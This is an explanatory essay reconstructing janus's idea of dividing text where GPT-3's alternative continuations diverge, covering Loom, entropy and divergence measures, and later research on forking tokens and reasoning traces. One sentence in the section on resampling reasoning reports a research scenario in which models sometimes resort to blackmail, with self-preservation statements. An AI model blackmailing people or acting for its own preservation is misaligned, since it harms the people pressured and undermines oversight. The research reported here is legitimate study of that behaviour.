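# "Parsing by counterfactual": janus on dividing text with GPT-3 continuations

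## The essay and the view of language models behind it

The pseudonymous writer janus published "Parsing by counterfactual", a short essay about dividing up text, on the blog generative.ink in about 2021. To parse a text is to split it into parts and work out how they fit together. Linguists usually do this with a grammar, but the essay uses GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Judging by its title and janus's other writing on GPT-3, the essay seems to place a boundary between units of text where the range of what the model could have written next, instead of the actual words, changes markedly.

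The best evidence for this reconstruction is a technique that janus calls "counterfactual parsing", in a guide to prompting adapted from the second half of *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, by Reynolds and McDonell (2021). To find where GPT-3's reasoning about a question ends, a program measures how probable the words "Thus, the correct answer is" are as a continuation at each position, and inserts them where that probability peaks. The phrase is counterfactual because GPT-3 never wrote it, but its probability still indicates where one task in the text ends and another starts.

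### From a passage to a tree

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, which makes it a base model. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and predicts, often a word or part of a word, and GPT-3 has a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model returns a probability p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the model, over hundreds of gigabytes of text, to give higher probability to the token that came next.

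The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of ten bits. Entropy is the average surprisal of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so it measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction.

To make the model write, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage, and feeds the longer passage back in. Suppose the passage is "She opened the" and, to use invented numbers, "door" has probability 0.6 and "letter" has 0.3. If "and" has probability 0.2 after "door", the path "door and" has probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A second run from the same three words may well draw "letter" instead, after which the two runs continue from different passages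 and need not converge.

In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) propose keeping all of these runs instead of just one. Each continuation (the text a model generates to follow a passage) can itself be continued in several ways, which produces a branching tree that they call a multiverse. The full tree is too large to write out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of only ten tokens, though almost all of them are gibberish with a probability near zero. A user sees only a sample of the tree, with more branches where the model assigns higher probability.

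The word comes from physics. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. janus develops the same idea in the blog post "Language models are multiverse generators", which compares a language model to the laws that govern how such a multiverse changes over time. The text so far corresponds to the present state, and the single story from one run corresponds to what an observer in one branch would see. A reader who recommended the post on the forum LessWrong, in *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, called this a "playful metaphysical frame", which seems about right. The analogy is inexact in places, since quantum branches can interfere with one another, whereas the probabilities of different texts simply add up.

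The tree is also uneven. At some positions a single token takes nearly all the probability, as "America" does after "the United States of", and forcing an alternative produces nonsense. At others the probability is spread over many tokens, and branching produces a variety of sensible continuations. Reynolds and McDonell therefore advise against branching at regular intervals and suggest adaptive branching, in which a program opens more branches where the model is less certain. Uncertainty is only a rough guide to where a story could change direction, because a model may be quite uncertain between "big" and "large" when the choice doesn't affect the rest of the story. Later experiments on forking tokens, whose replacement substantially changes the outcome of a text, address this problem.

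### What a text leaves open

Reynolds and McDonell name two reasons why continuations of the same passage differ. Dynamic multiplicity is the spread of futures that could follow from the same situation. For example, a coin in the air may land either way. Interpretational multiplicity is the spread of situations that the words so far might describe, since no passage specifies everything in its scene. A drawer that the author has not mentioned may hold a gun in one continuation and not exist in another. The tree of continuations will include both, although they contradict each other about what was already in the room.

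In one of janus's examples, a user writes "Translate French to English:" and then a French sentence. GPT-3 often continues with another French sentence, because the prompt could just as well be the start of a passage with several French lines. Putting the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it rules out that reading. janus writes that the model's output is a distribution over how any person might continue the text, and that different people may have different documents in mind.

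A formula makes the distinction exact. Write s for the underlying situation, which the text only partly determines. Then

p(future | text) = Σₛ p(s | text) × p(future | s, text)

The first factor carries the interpretational multiplicity and the second the dynamic. Entropy splits along the same line:

H(future | text) = I(future; s | text) + H(future | s, text)

Here I is the mutual information, the amount by which learning the situation would reduce uncertainty about the future, and H(future | s, text) is the uncertainty that would remain.

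For example, a story might have a stranger knock at night who is equally likely to be a friend or a thief. The householder lets a friend in nine times out of ten and a thief one time in ten. Over all continuations the stranger gets in half the time, so the entropy of the outcome is one bit. Once the reader knows who is knocking, it falls to 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits were interpretational. If the stranger is instead plainly a friend, but the householder is moody and opens the door half the time, the entropy is still one bit, but all of it is dynamic.

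Counting how the continuations turn out therefore cannot distinguish these two stories, because the model gives only the left-hand side of the formula. To distinguish them, someone has to intervene, such as by adding a sentence that settles who is at the door and then sampling again. Any method that looks for boundaries in the spread of continuations has the same problem. The spread can shrink because an ambiguity has been resolved or because events have played out, and those are different kinds of turning point in a story.

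Reynolds and McDonell claim that human readers do something similar. They call reading a multiversal act, in which the reader keeps in mind various ways the story could go and various things that could be true behind it. The meaning of a passage then depends on these unrealised alternatives as well as on what happens. A scene in which someone walks past an unlocked safe is tense because a theft could happen, even if none does. They argue this from how fiction works and ran no experiment on readers, so it is better treated as plausible literary theory than as a finding. The claim also explains the essay's title. If the meaning of a moment in a story depends partly on what could have happened instead, then the ends of scenes and topics should be detectable from the alternatives, and a language model can write those alternatives out.

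### Loom

That requires a tool for handling trees of text, and janus built one called Loom. According to Fiora Starlight's (2025) *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a printed collection of janus's posts, janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, at first through the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, before gaining direct access to the model through OpenAI's programming interface and using it to develop Loom. The user gives Loom a passage and sets the number and length of the continuations, then reads the branches, picks one or several to extend, and repeats. Starlight says the multiverse idea helped inspire the design. Work on Loom probably shaped the idea too, since Reynolds and McDonell say their framework came out of several months spent testing and designing interfaces for writing with GPT-3.

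Loom's documentation describes it in one line as an interface for writing branching texts. The code repository, socketteer's *loom*, gives more detail. Loom saves each tree as a JSON file, a common text format for structured data. A user can select a single token in a generated passage, step forwards and backwards through what the README calls counterfactual tokens, and apply the change. Loom must therefore have alternatives available for a selected token, but the README does not specify how many or whether the saved file keeps their probabilities.

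Loom also has a "block multiverse" mode, which is closer to what the essay needs. The user enters a passage and presses "Propagate", and Loom plots the possible next tokens as blocks that branch into further blocks. Clicking on a block zooms in on it and makes that branch the new starting point, which the README calls renormalizing. Pressing the button again plots what might follow from there. The user may also enter a "ground truth" continuation, the words that actually come next in an existing text. Loom then colours the blocks along that path black, showing the actual text among the possible alternatives.

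Loom has all the components needed for counterfactual parsing, but its README lists no function that computes a boundary. To divide a passage, a user holds down two keys and clicks where it should split.

### Would a chess engine count?

One forum reader found the blog post natural to think with and Loom "really interesting", but worried that the multiverse picture was compelling mainly because people are so good at reading meaning into text. Many other things branch too, including chess games. A chess engine such as Stockfish scores every legal move, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Doing this at every move produces a tree of possible games. The reader suggested that the post could be rewritten as "Stockfish is a multiverse generator", or with the poker program PioSolver in the title, and lose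 little except its beauty. The reader acknowledged that chess is slightly different because positions can recur, so the structure is not strictly a tree.

This is correct as a point about branching, since repeated choice among weighted options always gives a tree or something close to it. If the multiverse view meant only that, it would be a familiar idea under a more impressive name.

The best reply draws on the distinction between dynamic and interpretational multiplicity. A chess position, together with a record of castling rights and repeated positions, completely describes the state of the game. It leaves nothing to interpret, so all the variety among its futures is dynamic. A passage of prose never describes its situation completely. When a language model continues the passage, the new words determine what happens next and also facts about the present and the past, such as who wrote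 a letter or what sort of document the passage belongs to.

Poker complicates this reply because an opponent's cards are hidden, so a poker program has to consider different present states that fit all the visible information. But the rules fix what those states can be. In Texas hold'em there are 1,326 possible two-card hands, and fewer once some of the cards are visible. Nobody could list every state that fits the opening paragraph of a novel. The possibilities in text are therefore more numerous and open-ended than those in poker, which is a real difference but a more modest one than the language of multiverses suggests.

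The objection may hardly matter for the essay, because a method that finds boundaries by comparing possible futures needs a good predictor but not a unique one. If a chess engine's forecasts change sharply at move 23 and then settle, that change could reasonably mark where the middlegame turned.

### "Simulators" and after

The multiverse view describes a base model's output but does little to explain what produces it. In 2022 janus addressed that question in "Simulators", a long LessWrong post that remains the best known of these writings. When introducing *Language Ex Machina* on LessWrong, janus wrote that generating the multiverse of branching text around that document had helped form ideas central to the "Simulators" sequence.

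People who worked on AI safety had tended to treat GPT as an agent with goals of its own. In "Simulators", janus argued that a base model is better seen as a simulator of whatever processes produce text. The characters it writes, which janus calls simulacra, may have goals, but the simulator is not any of them. Starlight points out that the same model can produce a chatroom full of people who disagree, or a computer's log of stock prices, which contains no agent.

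The two ideas are closely related. A passage seldom contains enough information to identify the process that wrote it, so the model, in Starlight's summary, simulates a weighted superposition of many candidate processes, which gives the probabilities for the next token. This extends interpretational multiplicity from the facts of a scene to the author and the kind of document. One could infer from the theory a further kind of boundary, where one process ends and another takes over from it, as when a quotation ends and the narrator resumes. But "Simulators" does not need a method for dividing text to make its argument, and Starlight's account of what the post contributed does not include segmentation.

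The picture is also limited to base models. Companies that build chatbots train them further, rewarding them for keeping up one stable, helpful persona. Starlight writes that this extra training "foiled some of Janus's old frameworks", and janus studied in a separate post how it reduces the diversity of a model's outputs. Parsing by counterfactual relies on comparing alternative continuations and works less well when they are nearly all the same, so a chatbot is a poor substitute for GPT-3.

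"Parsing by counterfactual" itself has received little attention. The 2025 collection leaves it out, though its eleven pieces besides the preface include the multiverse post, "Simulators" and the prompting guide that describes counterfactual parsing. Starlight regrets omitting "Cyborgism" and "Mysteries of mode collapse", but not this essay. The LessWrong reader who recommended the multiverse post also named four other favourites from the blog, and this essay was not among them. Both lists are personal selections, so they show that admirers of janus's work have valued it for other things, not whether the idea is good.

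## How diverging continuations can mark a boundary

The text of "Parsing by counterfactual" was not available to consult, so the procedure below is a reconstruction and its examples are invented.

### From a passage to a curve

A program works through a finished text, such as a 500-token story, from left to right. At each position, it gives the model the text so far and gets back probabilities for the next token. It takes the token the author used and a few plausible alternatives, adds each one separately to the text so far, and has the model write perhaps twenty continuations of each version. The program doesn't use the rest of the author's story in this step, because one real ending can't be compared with a spread of possible endings.

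Suppose the passage so far is "The doctor shook her", the author's next word is "head", and a plausible alternative is "hand". The patient gets bad news in 18 of the 20 continuations after "head" and 4 of the 20 after "hand", so the choice of word has a large effect on the story.

The program needs some way to sort the continuations by outcome, which is the least mechanical part of the method. Answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the news is bad, are easy to count, but someone has to know in advance which question matters. A fixed list of topics is more general but less sensitive to plot. The program can also convert each continuation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measure the distances between the two groups. It then has to subtract the typical distance within each group, because otherwise any two sets of varied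 stories would seem far apart, even if the model had written both from the same passage.

Once the program has a number for each position, it can plot the numbers as a curve along the text. In this reconstruction, a boundary goes just before a token where the curve peaks above some threshold. The inserted-phrase technique in janus's prompting guide also uses a peak, but in the probability of one fixed phrase, which requires no sampling.

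To choose the alternatives, the program can use the adaptive branching that Reynolds and McDonell recommend for generating a tree of text. They see little point in branching where the top token has more than 99% of the probability, and suggest using a threshold on cumulative probability. The program could take tokens from most to least probable until their total reaches, say, 90%. That would give one candidate in the middle of a stock phrase and dozens at the start of a paragraph.

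Strictly speaking, the samples are not counterfactuals. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* distinguishes counterfactuals from interventions, following the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An intervention changes a token and generates everything after it afresh. A counterfactual is how this particular text would have continued if the token had been different but the random numbers used to pick tokens had stayed the same. One standard way to pick tokens, the Gumbel-max trick, adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and chooses the token with the highest total. Reusing the same random numbers after swapping a token then gives a true counterfactual.

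A story written by a person wasn't generated from such numbers, although a program can draw a set that would have produced the author's words. Using that set would probably make boundaries harder to find, because numbers fitted to the real ending would tend to pull the alternative version back towards it. The method compares whole distributions of outcomes, and fresh samples estimate those correctly. Fresh continuations are therefore the right thing to sample, although "counterfactual" is a slightly loose name for them.

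### Surprisal, entropy and divergence

There are at least three quantities that the curve could show. Write cₜ for the context x₁, …, xₜ. The surprisal of the author's next token is

sₜ = −log₂ p(xₜ₊₁ | cₜ)

Software usually reports a "logprob" instead, which is the natural logarithm of the probability, according to a classroom exercise from Calvin University. Dividing it by −0.693 gives surprisal in bits, so a logprob of −2.30 is a probability of 0.1 and a surprisal of 3.32 bits. Students doing the exercise also check that the logprobs of the tokens in a phrase add up to the logprob of the whole phrase. The same sum gives the logprob of an inserted phrase like "Thus, the correct answer is".

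The entropy of the next token ignores which word the author chose:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) log₂ p(v | cₜ)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Users of commercial models often see only the few most probable tokens, so they can't compute the sum exactly. If the top five tokens cover 80% of the probability, the rest of the vocabulary could add between about 0.6 and 3.6 bits.

Divergence needs the sampled continuations. Let P be the distribution of outcomes after the actual token, Q the distribution after an alternative, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

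D(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is again entropy, this time over outcomes. D is zero when the two distributions are identical, and one bit when they have no outcome in common. In the doctor example, P is (0.9, 0.1) and Q is (0.2, 0.8), so M is (0.55, 0.45). The entropies are 0.469 bits for P, 0.722 for Q and 0.993 for M, and the divergence is 0.993 − 0.595, or about 0.40 bits.

If someone tosses a fair coin to choose between "head" and "hand", has the model finish the story, and tells a friend only whether the news was bad, the friend learns, on average, 0.40 bits about how the coin landed.

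The formula gives both words equal weight, however likely the model thought them. A program could instead weight each branch by its probability:

Wₜ = H(Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) Pᵥ) − Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) H(Pᵥ)

Here Pᵥ is the distribution of outcomes after token v. The weighted divergence is the mutual information between the next token and the outcome, which is also how far, on average, the next token will move the model's forecast of how the story turns out. It can't exceed the entropy Hₜ, because the next token can't carry more information about the outcome than it carries in total. High entropy is therefore necessary for a large weighted divergence but doesn't guarantee one.

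The four invented cases below, all in bits, show how far the measures can disagree. Each assumes only two possible next tokens.

| Author's token and its alternative | Surprisal | Entropy | Divergence, equal weights | Divergence, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "big" (0.5) or "large" (0.5), same outcomes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "head" (0.5) or "hand" (0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
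| "head" (0.01) or "hand" (0.99) | 6.64 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| a misspelling (0.001) or the correct spelling (0.999), same outcomes | 9.97 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same surprisal and entropy, although one choice is trivial and the other decides the patient's news. The misspelling has the highest surprisal in the table but no effect on the story. In the third row, the two versions of divergence differ because the author chose a word to which the model gave a very low probability. Equal weighting registers this turn in full, while weighting by probability nearly erases it, because "hand" was by far the most likely word. Equal weighting seems better for dividing a text that already exists, since a twist still matters if the model gave it a one percent chance. However, any absurd alternative can produce a large divergence, so the program has to consider only plausible ones.

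The essay's title suggests that divergence between continuations is its signal. Measuring divergence would seem to require generating alternative continuations, whereas surprisal and entropy can be calculated directly from the model's probabilities. But the prompting guide's version of counterfactual parsing uses only the probability of a phrase, so janus may have had in mind a method that needs less computation than sampling thousands of stories.

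### Forks that are not boundaries

Even a perfect measurement of divergence might not find segments, because a story can fork in the middle of a scene. "Head" is a textbook forking token, but no editor would put a scene break between "her" and "head". Scenes also often change at points where very little about the story is being decided.

Predictable boundaries are just as much of a problem. In a novel with numbered chapters, a model that has read the end of chapter six and the word "Chapter" can predict "Seven" with near certainty. Surprisal, entropy and divergence are therefore all near zero at "Seven", even though it is part of an obvious boundary. The curve will probably rise a few tokens later, at the first sentence of the new chapter, because that sentence could be about almost anything. A program could find the boundary by looking slightly before the peak, but it would be relying on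 a convention of book design.

One fix is to allow boundaries only between sentences, as *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* (2026) does when it prompts models to divide text directly. The task then becomes a yes-or-no decision at the end of each sentence. With continuations, one could add up the divergence within each sentence and split the text before the sentences with the highest totals. This prevents a break in the middle of "shook her head", but it could still split a scene just before its climax, even if the same conversation continues for ten more sentences.

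The trouble lies partly in how that paper defines a segment. A segment should be "about one thing", and a scene can be about one thing even while its likely outcome keeps changing. Divergence measures how much depends on a word, so to find a change of subject, a program would do better to track which questions the continuations resolve differently. During the consultation, they differ on the diagnosis. After a break, they might differ on whether the patient's brother will sell the house, and hardly mention the doctor. The boundary would then go where one set of open questions replaces another. This seems closer to the idea of reading a text through its alternatives, though it makes sorting the continuations much harder.

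### Formatting, hindsight and scale

Authors usually mark breaks in their texts with full stops, blank lines, headings or rows of asterisks. A language model is trained on millions of these marks and learns that the text after them is less predictable. A one-line program that splits the text at blank lines would match an editor's scene breaks as well as a curve that peaks after every blank line. A fair test therefore needs that program as a baseline, and a version of the text with the formatting removed. Removing the formatting can also affect the result, because an unbroken block of prose is unusual and the model may reasonably predict fewer scene changes in it.

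Some boundaries are visible only in hindsight. Suppose a story briefly mentions gardening gloves on a wall, and forty pages later they turn out to be evidence in a murder. A reader looking back would say the murder plot began with the gloves. But when the model first reaches them, few of its continuations give them any importance, and removing them from the text barely changes the continuations. The divergence peaks later, when a detective picks up the gloves. In Reynolds and McDonell's terms, the early passage had interpretational multiplicity that only later words resolved. The method can't detect the boundary at the first mention because every forecast uses only the preceding text.

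A program that can look at the rest of the text can instead measure how much the earlier part helps to predict what the author wrote next. It computes the surprisal of the next fifty tokens with all of the preceding text and again with none of it, then subtracts the first total from the second. In the middle of a scene, the total might be 150 bits with the earlier text and 210 without, a difference of 60. Just after a change of subject, the totals might be 150 and 155. A boundary is a low point in this difference, where the earlier text stops helping with prediction. The method is arguably no longer parsing by counterfactual, because it samples no alternatives. It works from what the author wrote and nobody has to decide in advance which outcomes count, though it would probably still miss a single glove.

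Texts also have segments inside segments. A letter in a novel may contain a recipe, which may contain a list of ingredients. The length of the continuations largely determines which of these segments show up in the curve. Ten tokens are enough to show that the list has ended, but a change in the plot may need several hundred. If both lengths go into the same curve, small peaks from the ends of phrases will crowd the large ones. Running the procedure at several lengths gives several sets of boundaries, but a proper parse requires the small segments to fit inside the large ones, and the procedure doesn't guarantee this. Longer continuations are also noisier, because each has more chances to diverge for reasons unrelated to the token being tested.

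The threshold then turns a curve into a list of breaks, but it has no natural value, partly because of sampling noise. With twenty samples for each token, an outcome that should occur half the time will commonly occur anywhere from six to fourteen times, so even two tokens with the same effect on the story will show some divergence by chance. With two possible outcomes, chance alone pushes the estimate above about 0.12 bits roughly once in a hundred comparisons. A story of 500 positions with five alternatives at each requires 2,500 comparisons, so about 25 would exceed that value even if no word in the story mattered. Sorting the continuations into ten kinds of outcome adds more noise, since two equivalent tokens would then differ by something like 0.16 bits on average. A divergence of 0.40 bits is well above this noise, but many real turns in a story will produce smaller divergences.

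### The cost

Taking more samples reduces the noise but adds to an already large amount of computation. With 500 positions, 5 alternatives and 20 samples of each, the model has to generate 500 × 5 × 20 = 50,000 continuations, plus another 10,000 for the author's own tokens if those are not among the five. At 50 tokens each, the first 50,000 total 2.5 million tokens, or 5,000 times the length of the story. All the continuations then have to be read and sorted by outcome. Computing surprisal and entropy takes a single pass over the 500 tokens.

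Weighted divergence can't exceed entropy, so a program can skip any position where the entropy is below its threshold, without sampling anything. If one token has 99% of the probability, for example, the entropy is at most about 0.24 bits, even with the last 1% spread over GPT-3's whole vocabulary. If four positions in five were like this, the program would need only 10,000 continuations. But it would miss the unlikely twist in the third row of the table, which has low entropy and which only equal weighting would have caught. Testing just the first token of each sentence would reduce the number further, to 2,500 continuations for a story with 25 sentences, but the program would then never compare "head" with "hand".

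Nobody outside OpenAI can now run any version of this on the models janus used. *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, a write-up of research on GPT-3's glitch tokens, records that OpenAI set 4 January 2024 as the date for decommissioning all GPT-3 models. A new attempt would need a different base model, and the breaks could then fall in different places because the curve is built from one model's predictions. A stronger model might, for instance, predict a turn several sentences before GPT-3 would have.

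## What later experiments show about structure in language models

Suppose someone ran this procedure on a story and the curve peaked exactly where an editor would put the scene breaks. The model might represent segments internally, so that something in its computation changes when a scene ends. The segments might instead be a statistical feature of the text that any good predictor would reveal. Or the peaks might come only from punctuation and layout.

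If the peaks disappeared when the formatting was removed from the text, layout would be the likely cause. If they remained, and appeared in the same places across several models with different designs and training data, the statistics of the text would be enough to explain them. To show that a model represents segments, researchers would have to find a signal that marks the boundary in its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token when predicting the next one. They would then have to alter that signal and check that the model treats the text differently. The explanations can overlap, because a network trained on text full of scenes may well learn to represent them.

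Nobody seems to have run these tests on the method itself, so the evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues ran the experiment closest to janus's procedure. They used model-generated answers to test whether changing a single token could change the final answer. They didn't test the idea in "Parsing by counterfactual" or cite the essay, though they do cite janus's post about Loom.

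The model was a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. It first wrote an answer by taking the most probable token at every step. At each position in that answer, a program then took up to ten tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and had the model finish the answer 30 times from each one. A second model, Google's Gemini Flash, extracted the final answers. Averaging these, weighted by the probability of each branch, gives a forecast of the final answer at every position. When the forecast jumps from one position to the next, the token in between has changed the likely final answer.

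To find the jumps, the researchers reduced each forecast to one number, its distance from the first forecast. They then used Bayesian change-point detection, which fits the curve of these numbers with straight lines separated by abrupt breaks and estimates the probability of a break at each token.

Change-point detection only follows the path the model took, so they also used survival analysis to study the turns it could have taken. The hazard h at a position is the total probability of the alternatives that would move the forecast by more than a set distance. With two possible answers, the distance they used for their main results corresponds to moving from even odds to about 92 to 8. The chance of reaching position t without taking such a turn is

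S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

Even if the hazard were only 1% at every token, a 150-token answer would have a 22% chance of surviving to the end.

| Task | Answers with at least one change point | Average survival to the end |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip: keep track of a coin | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter: join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA: multiple-choice mathematics | 30% | 0.33 |
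| GSM8k: mathematics word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA: questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze: a short story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The story task most resembles janus's use of GPT-3, and it produced change points in only about two of thirty stories. However, the program recorded only which of the two endings each story reached, so a change of scene that didn't affect the ending would not have shown up.

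Some forking tokens were words that obviously mattered. In a question that depended on identifying an actress born on 19 June 1972, the leading forecast was Robin Tunney, the correct answer, until the model wrote "Mia" and the forecast shifted sharply to Mia Sara. Other forks were harder to explain. In a word problem about weekly electricity use, an opening bracket led mostly to the answer $3,528, while "by" in the same place led mostly to $504.

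*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from a small Llama model that suggest an alternative to the punctuation explanation for a fork at a bracket. In one, the model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left the birthday host out of its calculation. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and counted the host. The comma mattered because it ended the clause before the model had written a necessary detail. These cases are hand-picked, but they complicate the test of removing punctuation, because doing so can also remove some of the content.

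Some of the forks in the 2024 experiment were probably noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 continuations per alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 on a few. With that many, the forecast became smooth apart from a few sharp jumps. The remaining variation shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as sampling noise should. The 2024 paper also reports change points at tokens to which the model gave a high probability. A token with 95% probability can move the weighted forecast by at most five percentage points, so a large jump there must come from a neighbouring token or from noise.

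The smoother curves look more like a segmented text, with long steady stretches between a few forks. But a steady stretch only means that the final answer isn't changing, so it could cover several topics. The forks are also easy to miss if too few tokens are tested. With 30 samples per alternative, Bigelow and colleagues found that the error near forks more than doubled when they tested every sixteenth token instead of every fourth. At every thirty-second token, the program effectively missed the forks.

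### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, to ten hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and compared the final answers with those it gave with the sentence left in. They kept only the continuations whose replacement sentence differed in meaning, because a paraphrase reveals little about whether the original mattered.

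Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect than calculations. Janus's approach would need this sort of result, since a new plan is a natural place to begin a new segment. But the researchers divided the text into sentences beforehand, so although the experiment can rank sentences by importance, it can't show that the model's continuations would have revealed the sentence boundaries.

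They also tried a shortcut resembling the inserted phrase in janus's prompting guide. After each sentence, they stopped the model, added "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded its answers. By this measure, calculations mattered most. A calculation can change the answer the model would give if stopped there, even when an earlier plan had made that calculation almost inevitable. janus measured something different, the probability of the phrase itself, but the result is a reason to doubt that a shortcut will find the same turning points as full resampling.

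Even full resampling can underestimate a sentence's effect, because the model may write the same content again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stayed out of the reasoning, using a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision, while planning statements took more attempts to remove and had more effect. The same could happen in fiction. If a program replaces the sentence in which a detective picks up the gardening gloves, the model may have the detective find them on the next page. The divergence measured at that sentence would then be small, even though the sentence starts the murder plot.

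Some influences may have no boundary. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, then moved the opening sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible.

Two other papers give evidence about where forks occur. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives a real example of the "big" or "large" problem, in which a method based on entropy flagged a choice between "company" and "company's". *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that 83% of its forking points on a set of competition problems came "right after or in the middle of" a key reasoning step. This figure combines two cases that a method for finding boundaries has to distinguish. The paper also picks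 its forking points by the model's confidence, so the answer doesn't necessarily change at those points.

### Asking a model for the boundaries

Two papers from 2026 use a language model to divide text without comparing continuations. One of them, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026), has a model split a text into at most K coherent chunks, then split each chunk again until it reaches single tokens. This produces a tree in which every small chunk fits inside a larger one. Peaks in a divergence curve don't guarantee such nesting. The model also receives the whole text before dividing it, so it can use later text to place a boundary, which a forecast can't do.

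They compared these trees with a mathematical model that places the breaks at random, treating every possible division as equally likely. For example, ten tokens can be divided among four ordered chunks in 286 ways if chunks may be empty. Across 100 stories from Reddit, with K set to four, the chunk sizes at each level closely matched the random model's predictions.

They then calculated an entropy of about 2.5 nats (3.6 bits) per token from the random trees, close to the average surprisal that a language model gave to the stories. The best value of K ranged from two for simple children's stories to six for modern poetry, with higher values predicting higher entropy. They chose K by matching the chunk sizes, so the agreement on entropy isn't just a result of fitting.

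This striking result concerns only the sizes of the chunks, not their positions. Two people could divide a story in completely different places and still produce the same distribution of sizes. The random model fits well without any information about the text's content. The experiment therefore can't show that the language model's boundaries are the right ones, or that divergence would peak at them.

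*Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* checks where a model places topic boundaries. A program numbered the sentences of each document and asked GPT-3.5 for the numbers of the sentences that began a new topic. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit for near misses. They used ten articles that they had divided by hand, Wikipedia articles with the headings removed, and artificial documents made by joining unrelated Wikipedia sections.

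| Method | Divided by hand | Wikipedia | Joined sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Flan-T5, a smaller model trained for the task | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| BERT, splitting where sentence similarity is low | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| A break after every five sentences | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

GPT-3.5 did best on the hand-divided articles, although there were only ten. On Wikipedia it only modestly beat a program that ignores the text and puts a break after every fifth sentence. Comparing sentence similarity worked better on the joined sections, where the subject changes abruptly. Layout probably explains little of GPT-3.5's success, since the headings were removed and every possible break came at the end of a sentence. But when asked to divide an article, the model may use knowledge of how people divide articles, and that knowledge might not affect how it continues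 a story.

*Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* also describes a method much closer to janus's idea, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2021. It puts a boundary at each sentence where average surprisal peaks. The paper leaves this method out of its comparison, partly because Xing (2024) had found that prompting worked better. Xing's finding counts against using surprisal alone. Divergence might still do better, but that comparison remains to be done.

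### Evidence from inside the model

The clearest evidence that models represent units internally is at the level of words. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, often splits words in odd places. Llama 2's divides "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so the model has to put the word back together. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to identify nearby tokens from a model's hidden states. At the last token of a word or name, the probes quickly lost the ability to identify that token and the ones before it. The paper interprets this erasure as a sign that the model had combined the pieces into one unit.

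They then used erasure to divide documents, scoring every possible sequence of tokens and keeping the highest-scoring ones that didn't overlap. This method segmented text poorly. On Wikipedia text, about 45% of the sequences it recovered from Llama 2 were words or names, compared with 5% for Llama 3. In both models, it found fewer than 2% of the words that span several tokens.

Later work gives stronger evidence because it intervenes in the model. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, which carry information between token positions. They found some that copy whole words by attending to each word's last token. Disabling these heads in Llama 2 damaged translation but left word-for-word copying intact. When they instead disabled the heads that copy single tokens, the model paraphrased passages it would otherwise have repeated exactly.

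Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how language models combine the pieces of a split word. They took words that Llama 2 normally reads as one token, split them in two, and copied internal values from a word the model had assembled successfully into one it had not. In Llama 2's second layer, attention brings information about the first piece to the second, and the next part of the layer combines them. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models they tested, though sometimes over more layers. The method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it doesn't work for words that always take several tokens.

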